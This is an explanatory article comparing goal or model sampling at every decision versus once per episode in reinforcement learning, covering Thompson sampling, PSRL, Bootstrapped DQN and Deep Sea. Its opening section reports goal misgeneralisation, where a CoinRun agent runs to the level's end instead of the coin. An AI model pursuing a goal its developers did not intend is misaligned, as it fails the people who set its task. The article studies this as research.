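# Sampling a goal at every decision or once per episode

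## Two ways to act on an uncertain goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding the results of what it does. The rewards can fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the end of the level would have made the same moves and collected the same rewards. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent missed it and ran on competently to the end.

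Suppose that an agent in this position assigns some probability to each of the two goals, and then meets a situation in which they require different actions. One simple way to act is to draw a goal at random according to the probabilities and pursue it. The agent can draw again before every action, or it can draw once and keep that goal until the task is over. In a task of many steps, this choice can determine whether the agent makes any progress.

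### What training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the "training-compatible goal set" as every reward function under which the trained agent's action was the best one available in each state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward the coin and functions that reward the end of the level. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that optimises the different one in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it, with the coin as its example, among the ways an AI system can develop goals its developers did not intend.

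In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach one object at a time, such as a red cross, then made the goals conflict by placing the agents in mazes with two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects, counting how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The choices were fairly orderly, since scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

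These counts don't determine how the agent chooses. An agent that reaches the cross in 70 mazes and a ring in 30 may have settled on one object at the start of each maze, wavered on the way, or chosen based on the layout of the walls. It may also have a single goal and no probabilities over goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume something like this in their model, where the training process picks one goal uniformly at random from the compatible set and the agent has that goal from then on. The two sampling rules apply instead to agents that still have a distribution over goals when they act, whether a designer built it in or training produced something that behaves as if it were there.

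### Terms and symbols

A goal hypothesis g is one candidate goal for the agent, together with the policy for pursuing it. The policy is a rule that gives the probability π_g(a | h) of taking each action a after each history h, the record of what the agent has done and observed so far. For example, if the policy for "reach the coin" is to always jump when the coin is overhead, then π_g(jump | h) is 1 whenever the coin is overhead.

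The posterior is the set of probabilities that the goal hypotheses have after the data seen so far. These are the weights w(g), and they add up to 1. Bayes' rule sets them: each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, which the agent multiplies by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and then rescales so that the total is 1. For two hypotheses it is easiest to follow the ratio of the weights:

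w(coin) / w(end) = [prior(coin) / prior(end)] × [P(data | coin) / P(data | end)]

In a level with the coin at the far end, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the last factor is 1 and even a thousand more such levels would leave the ratio unchanged. An ideal Bayesian agent could tell which hypothesis is correct from a single level with the coin elsewhere, once it had touched the coin or the end and seen the reward. Trained networks learned the difference more slowly. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became less frequent as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased.

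An episode is a sequence of decisions after which the situation resets. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) uses episodes of a fixed, known length, but an episode can also end when the agent reaches a particular place.

The predictive distribution is what remains when one averages the policies over the uncertainty about the goal. For the next action it is

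p(a | h) = Σ_g w(g) π_g(a | h)

where the sum runs over all the goal hypotheses. Suppose that one goal has weight 0.7 and its policy goes left for certain, while the other has weight 0.3 and its policy goes left with probability 0.2. Then the predictive probability of going left is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, build agents on a formula of this form, in which each policy is the right one for one possible environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a close relative, a distribution over the agent's own next action under the name "self-model". There the average runs over whole universes with the agent inside them.

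### The two rules

Per-decision sampling goes as follows:

1. Draw a goal g from the weights w.
2. Take one action, with the probabilities that π_g gives after the current history.
3. Add the action and its result to the history, discard g, and return to step 1.

Unless stated otherwise, the agent updates the weights in step 1 only on new data from the world, not on its own earlier actions. Ortega and Braun's *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes a rule of this type, the Bayesian control rule. At each step, the agent draws an "operation mode" at random, takes the action that mode suggests, and updates the weights only on the environment's response.

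Per-episode sampling makes the draw outside the loop:

1. At the start of the episode, draw a goal g from the weights w.
2. At every decision until the episode ends, act with the probabilities that π_g gives after the current history.
3. When the episode is over, discard g, update the weights on what the episode revealed, and begin the next episode with a new draw.

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Osband and colleagues analyse, samples once per episode. Each hypothesis is a complete model of the environment, including its rewards. The agent draws one model, computes the policy that would be best if that model were true, and follows it for the whole episode. Because a model of the rewards specifies what is worth pursuing, the same method can be applied to goals with little change.

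A third rule averages the goals' values, using the same weights, and takes the course of action with the highest average, without sampling a goal. If two incompatible goals have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and achieving either is worth 1, this rule always pursues the first, whereas a sampling agent would draw the second 40% of the time.

### Thompson's two drugs

The idea of acting on a random draw goes back to William Thompson, who in 1933 considered how to test two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. As Ortega and Braun retell it, Thompson proposed that if the first drug currently has probability P of being the better one, a share P of the next patients should get it and the remaining 1 − P should get the other. A doctor who always prescribed whichever drug currently looked better might abandon the better drug for good after a run of bad luck. Under Thompson's rule,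 some patients still get the drug that looks worse, but fewer do as the evidence against it grows. The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes this as apparently the first adaptive trial design proposed.

Statisticians now describe the problem as a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates the player does not know. Thompson sampling chooses each lever with the posterior probability that it is the better one. The player can do this without calculating that probability, by drawing one hypothesis about the payout rates from the posterior and pulling the lever that would be better if the hypothesis were true.

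*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) gives figures that illustrate the rule. One lever has paid out on 600 of 1,000 pulls, another on 1 of 3. If the player began with all payout rates equally likely, the expected rates are now about 0.6 and 0.4. A greedy player would always pull the first lever. But three pulls are very little evidence, and the second lever still has a probability of about 18 per cent of being better than 0.6. A player who follows Thompson's rule therefore pulls it a little less than one time in five. After that pull, the player draws again with the probability updated to about 32 per cent if the lever paid out, or about 9 per cent if it did not.

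This is both per-decision and per-episode sampling, because each pull is a complete task with one decision, and only what the player has learned carries over to the next pull. Sampling before every action is therefore the same as sampling at the start of every episode. Under either rule, the probability of taking action a is the probability of drawing each goal times the probability that its policy takes a, summed over the goals. This sum is the predictive distribution p(a | h), so with a single decision, drawing a goal and then an action gives the same distribution over actions as drawing the action directly from the average.

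The two rules can differ only from an episode's second decision onward, when one requires a new draw and the other keeps the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) covers both cases. In the bandit, the player draws a new hypothesis before each pull, while in longer tasks the agent draws one hypothesis for each trial. An earlier version of the tutorial, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), explains why drawing once per trial is still Thompson sampling. It treats a whole episode as one pull of the bandit and a whole policy as one lever. The agent then chooses among policies as the doctor chose among drugs, and switching policies mid-episode would be like changing a patient's drug partway through a course of treatment.

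### A corridor with a goal at each end

In a simple example, an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −10 to +10. At every decision it moves one position left or right. There are two goal hypotheses, each with a weight of one half. Goal L is to reach −10, and its policy always steps left. Goal R is to reach +10, and its policy always steps right. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end.

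Nothing the agent sees on the way helps it decide which hypothesis is true. It observes only its own position, and both hypotheses predict equally well where a step to the left will take it. If the weights are not updated on the agent's own moves, they stay at one half each until it reaches an end. Russo and colleagues use a chain of states with the same feature, in which only one end carries a reward and both ends are equally likely to be the rewarded one.

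Below are the first six moves of one possible episode under each rule. A coin could have supplied the draws.

| Move | Per-decision: goal drawn | Per-decision: new position | Per-episode: goal kept | Per-episode: new position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L | −1 | R | +1 |
| 2 | R | 0 | R | +2 |
| 3 | R | +1 | R | +3 |
| 4 | L | 0 | R | +4 |
| 5 | R | +1 | R | +5 |
| 6 | L | 0 | R | +6 |

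After six moves, the agent that redraws its goal at every move is back where it started, and it will usually wander for a long time before reaching an end. The agent that kept its first goal is more than halfway to +10. In another episode, it might have drawn L and walked just as steadily the other way.

An observer who saw only the first move could not tell which rule the agent was following. The second move in this episode shows that the agent samples a goal at every decision, because the agent turns around, which neither the policy for L nor the policy for R ever does. A straight walk would be weaker evidence for sampling once per episode, since separate draws can pick the same goal by chance.

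A program can choose actions without drawing a goal, using only the predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible next action after every history. The program looks up p(a | h), draws an action, adds it to the history and repeats. In the corridor, the first look-up gives each direction a probability of one half. After a step to the left, the probabilities depend on whether that step counts as evidence that the goal is L. Does this program behave like an agent that redraws its goal at every decision, or like one that draws a goal at the start and keeps it?

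## What redrawing at every step does to a course of action

The two agents would fare very differently in the corridor. One redraws its goal before every move, with both weights fixed at one half. Each draw sends it left or right with equal probability, whatever it drew before, so its position follows a simple random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin.

### A random walk between two goals

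The agent moves right ten times in a row with probability 2^−10, and left ten times in a row with the same probability, so it walks straight to one end or the other with probability 2 × 2^−10 = 1/512. After ten moves it is on average only about 2.5 positions from its starting point, and in about a quarter of episodes it is back where it began.

To find how long it takes to reach an end, let T(x) be the average number of moves it still needs from position x. It spends one move and is then at x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability, so

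T(x) = 1 + ½ T(x − 1) + ½ T(x + 1)

with T equal to 0 at both ends. The solution is T(x) = 100 − x², which gives 100 moves from the start. An agent that draws one goal and keeps it needs 10.

If the ends are N positions away, the agent that redraws its goal at every step needs N² moves on average to reach one, and the agent that draws once needs N. Both eventually arrive, but a time limit makes redrawing much worse. If the episode stops after N moves, the redrawing agent reaches an end only when all N draws agree. The probability of this is 2^(1−N), which halves with each added position and is 1 in 524,288 when the ends are 20 positions away.

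All this assumes the weights are evenly divided. The table gives the same quantities for the original corridor as goal R becomes more probable.

| Weight of R | Redrawing: straight walk to an end | Redrawing: average moves to an end | Redrawing: finishes at −10 | One draw per episode: finishes at −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 48 | 1.7% | 40% |
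| 0.75 | 5.6% | 20 | 1 in 59,000 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12.5 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 10% |

At a weight of 0.9, the agent draws R ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 positions per move on average, so it needs about 12.5 moves to cover ten positions. An agent that is fairly sure of its goal therefore loses little time by redrawing.

It also almost never reaches the other goal. To finish at −10, it must draw L ten more times than R before it draws R ten more times than L, which has probability 1/(1 + 9^10). An agent that draws once per episode goes to −10 in one episode out of ten. Over a long enough walk, redrawing gives nearly the same result as always pursuing the more probable goal, but by a less direct path.

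### Why a hypothesis needs a run of steps

The agent in the corridor has nothing to learn until it reaches an end. Strens argued in 2000 that this is a general reason to keep a draw. He was responding to a method published the year before by Dearden, Friedman and Andre, in which the agent resampled its hypotheses as often as possible. Keeping the same hypothesis for several steps saves computation, but Strens thought the greater advantage was consistent exploration, in which "a hypothesis can be tested through taking a coherent course of action". An agent can test the hypothesis that there is a reward at the far end of a corridor only by going there, and if it switches to another hypothesis halfway, it has tested neither.

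Strens offered this as an intuition, pointing out that people learn in the same way. His experiments fit the intuition but don't isolate the effect, because the methods he compared differed in more than how often they drew a hypothesis. In a problem called Loop, repeating one action takes the agent round a circuit that gives a reward of 2 every five moves, while repeating the other takes it round a circuit that gives 1. Strens's agent collected 377 out of a possible 400 in its first 1,000 moves, and an earlier Bayesian method collected 326.

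Researchers now use the term "deep exploration" for what Strens wanted. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) describe an agent that sometimes takes actions that put it in a position to learn something later in the episode, even though the actions themselves earn no reward and teach it nothing. The first step to the right in the corridor is such an action, and it is worth taking only if nine more follow.

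Redrawing is usually contrasted with dithering, in which an agent mostly takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Redrawing from a posterior is more selective, because the agent never again draws a hypothesis it has ruled out. This makes a large difference in a bandit but none in the corridor, where the agent can't rule out either hypothesis along the way and each draw is a coin toss.

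Several researchers have nevertheless proposed redrawing at every step for long tasks. A 1998 algorithm by Dearden and colleagues resamples at every timestep, but *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) concludes that it does not explore deeply. Ortega and Braun's control rule also redraws at every step, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits them with first proposing Thompson sampling for general environments.

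### The same agent under both rules

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* directly compares Thompson sampling with a new draw at every timestep and with a single draw per episode. The agent starts in the middle of the chain with a reward at one unknown end, whose states run from −N to +N. The researchers tested both methods with two different priors.

The informed prior encodes how the agent's moves work and the fact that exactly one end has a reward. If the agent draws once per episode, it learns the best policy in a single episode, because it walks to one end, and if it finds no reward there, the reward must be at the other. If it draws at every timestep, it moves at random until it reaches an end.

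The tutorial gives "a minimum of 2^N episodes" before the first expected reward, which is too high by a factor of two. An episode of N steps reaches one particular end with probability 2^−N, but it reaches one end or the other with probability 2^(1−N), and reaching either end shows the agent where the reward is. The agent therefore needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average to locate the reward. If it has reached the empty end, it collects the reward in the next episode. The figure is also an average, not a minimum, because an agent could reach an end in its first episode. It still grows exponentially with N, and for N = 10 it is 512 episodes, compared with one for the agent that keeps its draw.

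With the uninformed prior, the agent starts out not knowing where its actions lead or what reward any state gives. Redrawing at every timestep still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap still widened as the chain grew, but the result was "not as hopeless" as with the informed prior. According to the tutorial, this is because shallow exploration has no value under the informed prior. The informed agent already knows everything about the chain except what is at the ends, while an uninformed agent learns something from almost any move into a new state.

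### Bootstrapped DQN and its two variants

Osband, Blundell and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison with neural networks in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much reward will follow each action. Their version has several output branches, or heads, which start from different random values and can each learn from a separate random share of the data. The heads' estimates differ in situations the agent has rarely seen, and the researchers use these differences in place of a posterior. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions with the highest estimates from that head until the episode ends.

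The test was a set of chains of increasing length N, all with more than three states. The agent began near the left end, each episode lasted N + 9 steps, and the best policy was to go right every time. The researchers compared three ways of using the heads:

- Bootstrapped DQN followed one head for a whole episode.
- Thompson DQN was the same except that it picked a new head at every timestep.
- Ensemble DQN took a vote among the heads at every step.

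Each method ran for 2,000 episodes on each chain with each of three random seeds, and counted as successful once it had completed 100 episodes with the highest possible reward. Only Bootstrapped DQN kept succeeding as the chains grew long.

For comparison, they plotted a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the expected learning time of any shallow exploration strategy. The 99 matches the number of perfect episodes still needed after the first, and the other term doubles with each added state. The bound is 611 episodes at N = 20 and 2,147 at N = 22, which is more than the experiment allowed.

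Bootstrapped DQN needs only one head that overrates the untried action at the furthest state reached so far. A head that favoured going right everywhere from the outset would be exponentially unlikely, but it isn't required. Training carries the high estimate back towards the start of the chain, so when the agent next picks this head, it goes to that furthest state and tries the action. Thompson DQN has the same heads, but the agent is likely to pick a different one before it gets there. The vote probably fails for another reason. It can be perfectly steady from step to step, but a single head that gives the far end a high value will always be outvoted. Strens had already warned that combining several hypotheses in this way might harm goal-directed exploration.

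### What later tests add

The 2016 chain was an easier test than it looked. Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Successor Uncertainties* that the same action leads towards the goal in every state, so an agent can succeed while ignoring which state it is in. They show that a network with a single neuron could solve a similar task of any length in a median of one episode. They then used a tree in which the agent must choose correctly L times in a row, with the correct action assigned at random in each state. Bootstrapped DQN still solved large trees, but two other methods that sample value estimates did no better than acting at random.

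A proof in the same paper helps to explain those failures. If an agent draws its estimates for different states independently, with no built-in preference among the actions in any state, the probability that it carries out a given sequence of L actions is at most 2^−L, even if it keeps the draw for the entire episode. Such a draw is like a set of coin tosses made in advance. In the corridor, keeping it could be worse than redrawing. If the toss for position 0 came out "right" and the toss for position 1 came out "left", the agent would step back and forth between them until the episode ended. Overall, it would reach one end or the other with probability 1/512, however long the episode lasted. Keeping a draw therefore helps the agent only when what it draws coordinates its actions across states, as the goal of reaching +10 does.

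The standard test is now Deep Sea, which Osband, Van Roy and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper. The agent moves down a grid of N by N cells, one row per step, going left or right each time. A chest in the far corner holds either treasure or a bomb, and the agent can open it only by going right at every step, with a small penalty for each step towards it. An agent acting at random needs 2^N episodes on average to open the chest, about a quadrillion for N = 50. An agent that draws a hypothesis once per episode draws "treasure" half the time, and in each of those episodes it either learns the way through at least one more row or opens the chest, so on average it finishes within 2N episodes. If it redrew at every row, it would turn away from the chest whenever it drew "bomb", and even if it already knew the way, it would need N consecutive draws of "treasure" to get there.

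Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Bootstrapped DQN on a version of Deep Sea with sizes from 10 to 50. They scrambled the meaning of the two actions in each cell, which removes the shortcut in the old chain. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew gracefully with size, while that of the other two agents they tried, a plain DQN and an actor-critic agent, did not. The result confirms that Bootstrapped DQN explores deeply, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of keeping one head for a whole episode from the rest of its design.

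*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an agent that has since outperformed this method. It trains a single network on a random reweighting of past experience mixed with invented experience, then freezes the network for the episode. The agent solved Deep Sea at size 20 in about 600 episodes, compared with about 5,200 for an improved Bootstrapped DQN, and solved size 50 in about 1,900. Both agents keep one draw per episode, so the gap must come from the quality of the draws. Without the invented experience, Vashishtha's agent failed with all ten random seeds, because every draw came from episodes that had found no reward and none gave the agent a reason to go anywhere new.

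An agent can also explore deeply while deciding afresh at each step. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) describes a rule by which the agent judges at every step whether exploring is likely to bring an improvement, using values from a plan fixed at the start of the episode. On Deep Sea, the rule matched or beat PSRL, which draws one model per episode, at every size tested. Because the rule does not draw a new hypothesis at each step, successive decisions do not send the agent in unrelated directions.

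The direct evidence against redrawing comes from two small experiments, run by overlapping groups of researchers on chains built to expose the problem. Their results are unsurprising given the arithmetic of a random walk, but for the same reason they apply only to tasks with the same structure.

### When redrawing does no harm

The two rules are identical when there is only one decision, as for each of Thompson's patients. Redrawing is also harmless as long as the goals agree on the next action. If the corridor were T-shaped, with a stem of ten positions before the branch, both policies would go straight up the stem, and redrawing at every step would not change the agent's actions until it reached the junction. Agents may often be in this situation. When Osband, Blundell and colleagues examined the heads of Bootstrapped DQN on Atari video games, they found that the heads all agreed at clearly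 crucial moments and differed at less important ones. Where that holds, switching heads would do little harm.

In other tasks the goals conflict, but no action depends on a later one to complete it. Suppose the agent in the corridor makes ten moves, and the true goal gives one point for each step to the left, wherever the agent is. With weights of one half, redrawing at every step and keeping one draw both score 5 points on average, and only the spread differs. An agent that keeps one draw scores 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, while one that redraws scores between 2 and 8 in about 98 per cent of episodes.

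Atari games lie between this and the corridor. Osband, Blundell and colleagues reported that Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than an ordinary DQN, but noted that in many of the games small rewards lead an agent to the best policy without deep exploration. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained a similar agent, with separate networks in place of heads, on 55 of the games. In most of the games where it beat a single network, it did so only when its members voted on each action after training. A single member, acting alone for a whole episode as it had in training, did significantly worse than the ordinary agent. The researchers attributed this to each member having to learn mostly from the other members' play, and they caution that this effect may hide a real benefit from exploring more widely.

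## Keeping one draw, and for how long

In the corridor, an agent that draws a goal once per episode keeps it for exactly as long as it needs to, because the episode ends when the agent arrives. In other tasks, an episode may continue long after the agent has found out that its goal was wrong, and some tasks have no episodes at all. PSRL, the standard form of per-episode sampling, has a mathematical guarantee, and attempts to extend the proof to tasks without episodes have produced several rules for how long to keep a draw.

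### Why PSRL has a guarantee

In the version of PSRL that Osband and colleagues analysed in 2013, every episode lasts τ steps. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a model M from its posterior. It then follows μ, the policy that would earn the most reward over τ steps if M were true.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the reward the agent misses because it does not know the true model. Let V(μ, M) be the average reward that policy μ earns in an episode if M is the true model. If the true model is M* and its best policy is μ*, the regret of an episode in which the agent follows μ is V(μ*, M*) − V(μ, M*). This difference is hard to bound directly because the agent never observes μ*.

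A short lemma gets round the problem. Suppose that the true model is itself a random draw from the agent's prior. Given the data at the start of an episode, the probabilities for M* are then the posterior, and the agent draws M from that same posterior. M and M* are usually different models, but they have the same distribution, so anything that depends only on the model has the same average for both. The best achievable reward is one such quantity:

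E[V(μ*, M*)] = E[V(μ, M)]

The expected regret therefore also equals the average of V(μ, M) − V(μ, M*), the gap between the reward the sampled model predicts for the agent's policy and the reward that policy actually earns.

The chest in Deep Sea is a small example. Suppose the agent knows the way to the chest, which is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Leaving it shut earns 0. If we ignore the small penalties for each step, there are four equally likely cases.

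| In the chest | Agent draws | Agent's action | Regret | Predicted minus actual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasure | Treasure | Opens it | 0 | 0 |
| Treasure | Bomb | Leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| Bomb | Treasure | Opens it | 1 | 2 |
| Bomb | Bomb | Leaves it | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ in the middle rows, but both average ½. The final column is the useful one for a proof, because an agent tends to correct wrong predictions about the policy it is using. For example, an agent that opens the chest and finds a bomb will never draw "treasure" again.

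Osband and colleagues added up these prediction errors and proved that the expected regret after T steps is at most of order

τ S √(A T log(SAT))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Four times as many steps allow only about twice as much regret, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound holds for any prior, but it is an average over environments drawn from that prior, and it promises nothing to an agent whose prior rules out the true environment.

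PSRL also outperformed UCRL2, an algorithm with a similar guarantee that plans with the most favourable model the data allow, in a simulated river with six states. The agent must swim against the current to reach the large reward. Over 10,000 steps, PSRL's regret was about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2.

The lemma applies equally to a model drawn before every action, so it does not by itself favour keeping a draw. The proof also requires the agent to follow μ for the whole episode, because V(μ, M) is the predicted reward from following one policy for a whole episode. If the agent changes models halfway, its behaviour may not be optimal under any of them, and the prediction no longer applies.

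### What the agent ignores until the next draw

During an episode, μ depends on the agent's current state but not on what the agent is learning about the model. Suppose an episode in the corridor lasts 30 moves, only one end has a reward, and the episode continues if the agent finds the other end empty. An agent that has drawn R reaches +10 after ten moves. If there is no reward there, it has conclusive evidence that its draw was wrong, and the 20 remaining moves are just enough to walk to −10. Under PSRL, however, the agent keeps following a policy that treats +10 as the goal, so it earns nothing in half of all first episodes.

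A Bayes-optimal agent would turn around and find the reward every time. It takes the actions that earn the most reward on average given its uncertainty, counting the benefit of what it will learn along the way. It treats its posterior as part of the state and plans how each action will change that posterior, rather than drawing a hypothesis.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a grid that has one hidden goal square. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps the squares where the goal could be until it finds the goal. The posterior-sampling agent guesses a square, takes the shortest route there, and then guesses again from the squares it hasn't ruled out, often crossing ones it has already checked. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well from its second 15-step episode onward as an agent that knew the goal's location,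 while posterior sampling took six episodes to reach that level.

This kind of search is distinctive enough that *ContraBAR* (2023) uses it to test whether a trained agent is close to Bayes-optimal. The paper checks that the agent searches the possible locations of a single reward systematically and goes straight to the reward in later episodes.

Strens had called PSRL "Bayesian dynamic programming", but Osband and colleagues renamed it because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour. PSRL is much easier to compute because it solves one fully specified model per episode, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent must plan for every way its beliefs could develop, which is feasible only in very small tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues approximated Bayes-optimal behaviour by training an agent on many related tasks. One network summarised the agent's experience as an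 approximate posterior, and the policy took that summary as an input. In the grid, their agent matched the fully informed one from the third episode.

The Bayes-optimal agent can reconsider at every step without dithering, because each step is part of a plan that already accounts for what the agent may learn. Redrawing in the corridor is a problem because the agent reconsiders at random, with no new evidence.

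### When there is no episode

Some tasks never reset, so the agent needs another rule for when to redraw. Strens proposed a new draw every N steps, with N related to how many moves ahead the agent will probably need to plan. In his Maze problem, where the agent collects flags on the way to a goal, it redrew whenever it returned to the start, and also every 24 steps because it might never return. Strens pointed out that the interval limits how long the agent can explore consistently.

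*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes problems with a fixed interval between draws. If the interval is too short for the best policy to produce its reward, the agent may never learn that policy. If it is far too long, the agent keeps acting on an old draw while new data accumulate. Even with a well-chosen interval, the agent can lose some reward at each switch, and those losses become rarer only if the switches do.

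One remedy is to make the intervals grow. UCRL2 starts a new interval only when the agent has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. When Osband and colleagues tried this rule with PSRL on the river without resets, PSRL's regret was about 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2.

Proving that it works was harder. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published a proof for a similar method, Lazy-PSRL, in 2015, but Osband and Van Roy found a mistake in it. The proof uses a lemma that equates two averages at the start of an interval, but it also needs them to be equal after weighting each interval by its length. That can fail when the length depends on which model is true.

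Their counterexample has one state and one action. The action either always gives a reward of 1 or never gives a reward, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward, or after 1,000 steps without one.

- With probability ¼, the action pays 0 and the agent has drawn 1. The sampled model is then too high by 1 for 1,000 steps.
- With probability ¼, the action pays 1 and the agent has drawn 0. The sampled model is too low by 1, but only for one step, after which the agent knows the truth.
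- In the remaining cases, the draw is correct.

Over 1,000 steps, the total sampled reward exceeds the total true reward by an average of 1,000/4 − 1/4 = 249.75, but the proof required an average difference of zero. This does not show that Lazy-PSRL performs badly, and Osband and Van Roy suggested treating the theorem as a conjecture.

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, repaired the argument by adding a second rule. Their agent redraws when it has more than doubled its visits to some combination of state and action, or when the current interval is one step longer than the previous one, whichever happens first. The maximum length of each interval is therefore fixed when the agent draws, whichever model is true, and this was the step missing from the earlier proof. Under the length rule alone, the intervals would last 2, 3, 4 steps and so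 on. The first 10,000 steps would contain about 140 intervals, the last about 140 steps long.

Their bound on regret is of order H S √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. H limits the total reward an agent can lose by starting in the worst state instead of the best. If the corridor gave a reward of 1 per move at its right-hand end, an agent starting at the left-hand end would miss about 20 rewards on the way, so H would be about 20. The proof allows a loss of up to H + 1 for every redraw, and the two rules keep the number of redraws below √(2SAT log T). An agent that redrew at every step would make T draws, so the same argument would give no useful bound.

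The visit rule suits an agent that has to learn what its actions do, the problem Ouyang and colleagues studied. In the corridor, it would repeatedly interrupt the agent's first walk. The first move from a new position raises the count for that move from zero to one, which is more than double, so the agent would redraw after every such move even though it had learned nothing about where the reward was.

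The guarantee also requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Osband and Van Roy give the example of an agent that chooses once between "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and "hell", which never gives any reward. If the agent can't tell which is which, its expected regret is at least T/2 under any algorithm.

### Redrawing with a fixed probability

Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, object that visit counts are of little use in large environments, where an agent may rarely see the same state twice. Under their simpler rule, the agent redraws its model with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise keeps the current one. Because this probability does not depend on the true model or the sampled one, the rule avoids the problem in the counterexample, and the proof is simpler than that of Ouyang and colleagues.

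When planning between draws, the agent multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γ^n. This matches the redrawing rule, since γ^n is also the probability that the agent keeps its current draw through the next n chances to redraw.

The average length of a commitment is

1(1 − γ) + 2γ(1 − γ) + 3γ²(1 − γ) + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Individual commitments vary a great deal. About half last fewer than 70 steps, and about one in twenty lasts more than 300.

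With γ = 0, the agent redraws at every step, and as γ approaches 1 it almost never does, so the rule covers everything between the two extremes. In the corridor with equal weights and ends N positions away, an agent that redraws with probability p = 1 − γ needs

N + N(N − 1) p / (2 − p)

moves on average to reach an end. The table gives the results for N = 10.

| Chance of redrawing at each step | Average steps per draw | Straight walk to an end | Average moves to an end |
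| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 63% | 14.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96% | 10.5 |
| 0 | No redraw | 100% | 10 |

Keeping a draw for about as long as the task takes gives most of the benefit. Extending the average commitment from 1 step to 10 saves about 85 moves, and extending it from 10 to 100 saves only about four more. This supports Strens's advice to base the interval on the planning horizon, at least when the agent knows roughly how long that is.

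Xu and colleagues prove that setting γ = 1 − √(SA/T) gives a regret bound of the same order as Ouyang and colleagues' bound, with a slightly different quantity in place of H. For a corridor with 21 positions and two actions, this formula gives 0.99 when T is 420,000. If γ stays fixed as T grows, the average loss per step does not shrink to zero, so the agent must keep each draw longer over time.

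Osband and Van Roy suggest another option that avoids sudden switches. The agent draws a new model at every step but acts on a running average of its draws, in which the newest has a weight of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the average moves only 1 per cent of the way towards each new draw.

### Robots that choose their movements in chunks

Robots that learn by imitation face a similar choice many times a second. In behavioural cloning, a network learns from human demonstrations to predict the action a person would take given the latest camera images. People do the same task in different ways, so the network learns a distribution over actions, and the robot samples from it. The robot may switch between samples, usually changing how it does the task, whereas the agent in the corridor switched between goals.

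Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, give the example of a robot that must catch a moving trolley after learning from both left-handed and right-handed people. If it samples afresh too often, it may start towards one side and then the other, making its path jittery. The usual remedy is action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before looking again. This makes the path steadier, but the robot reacts late when the trolley changes course. Some systems execute 8 actions at a time, and others 50 or more. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that no single length is best for every task. Longer chunks help when the demonstrator's actions depend strongly on earlier ones, and shorter ones when the surroundings are hard to predict.

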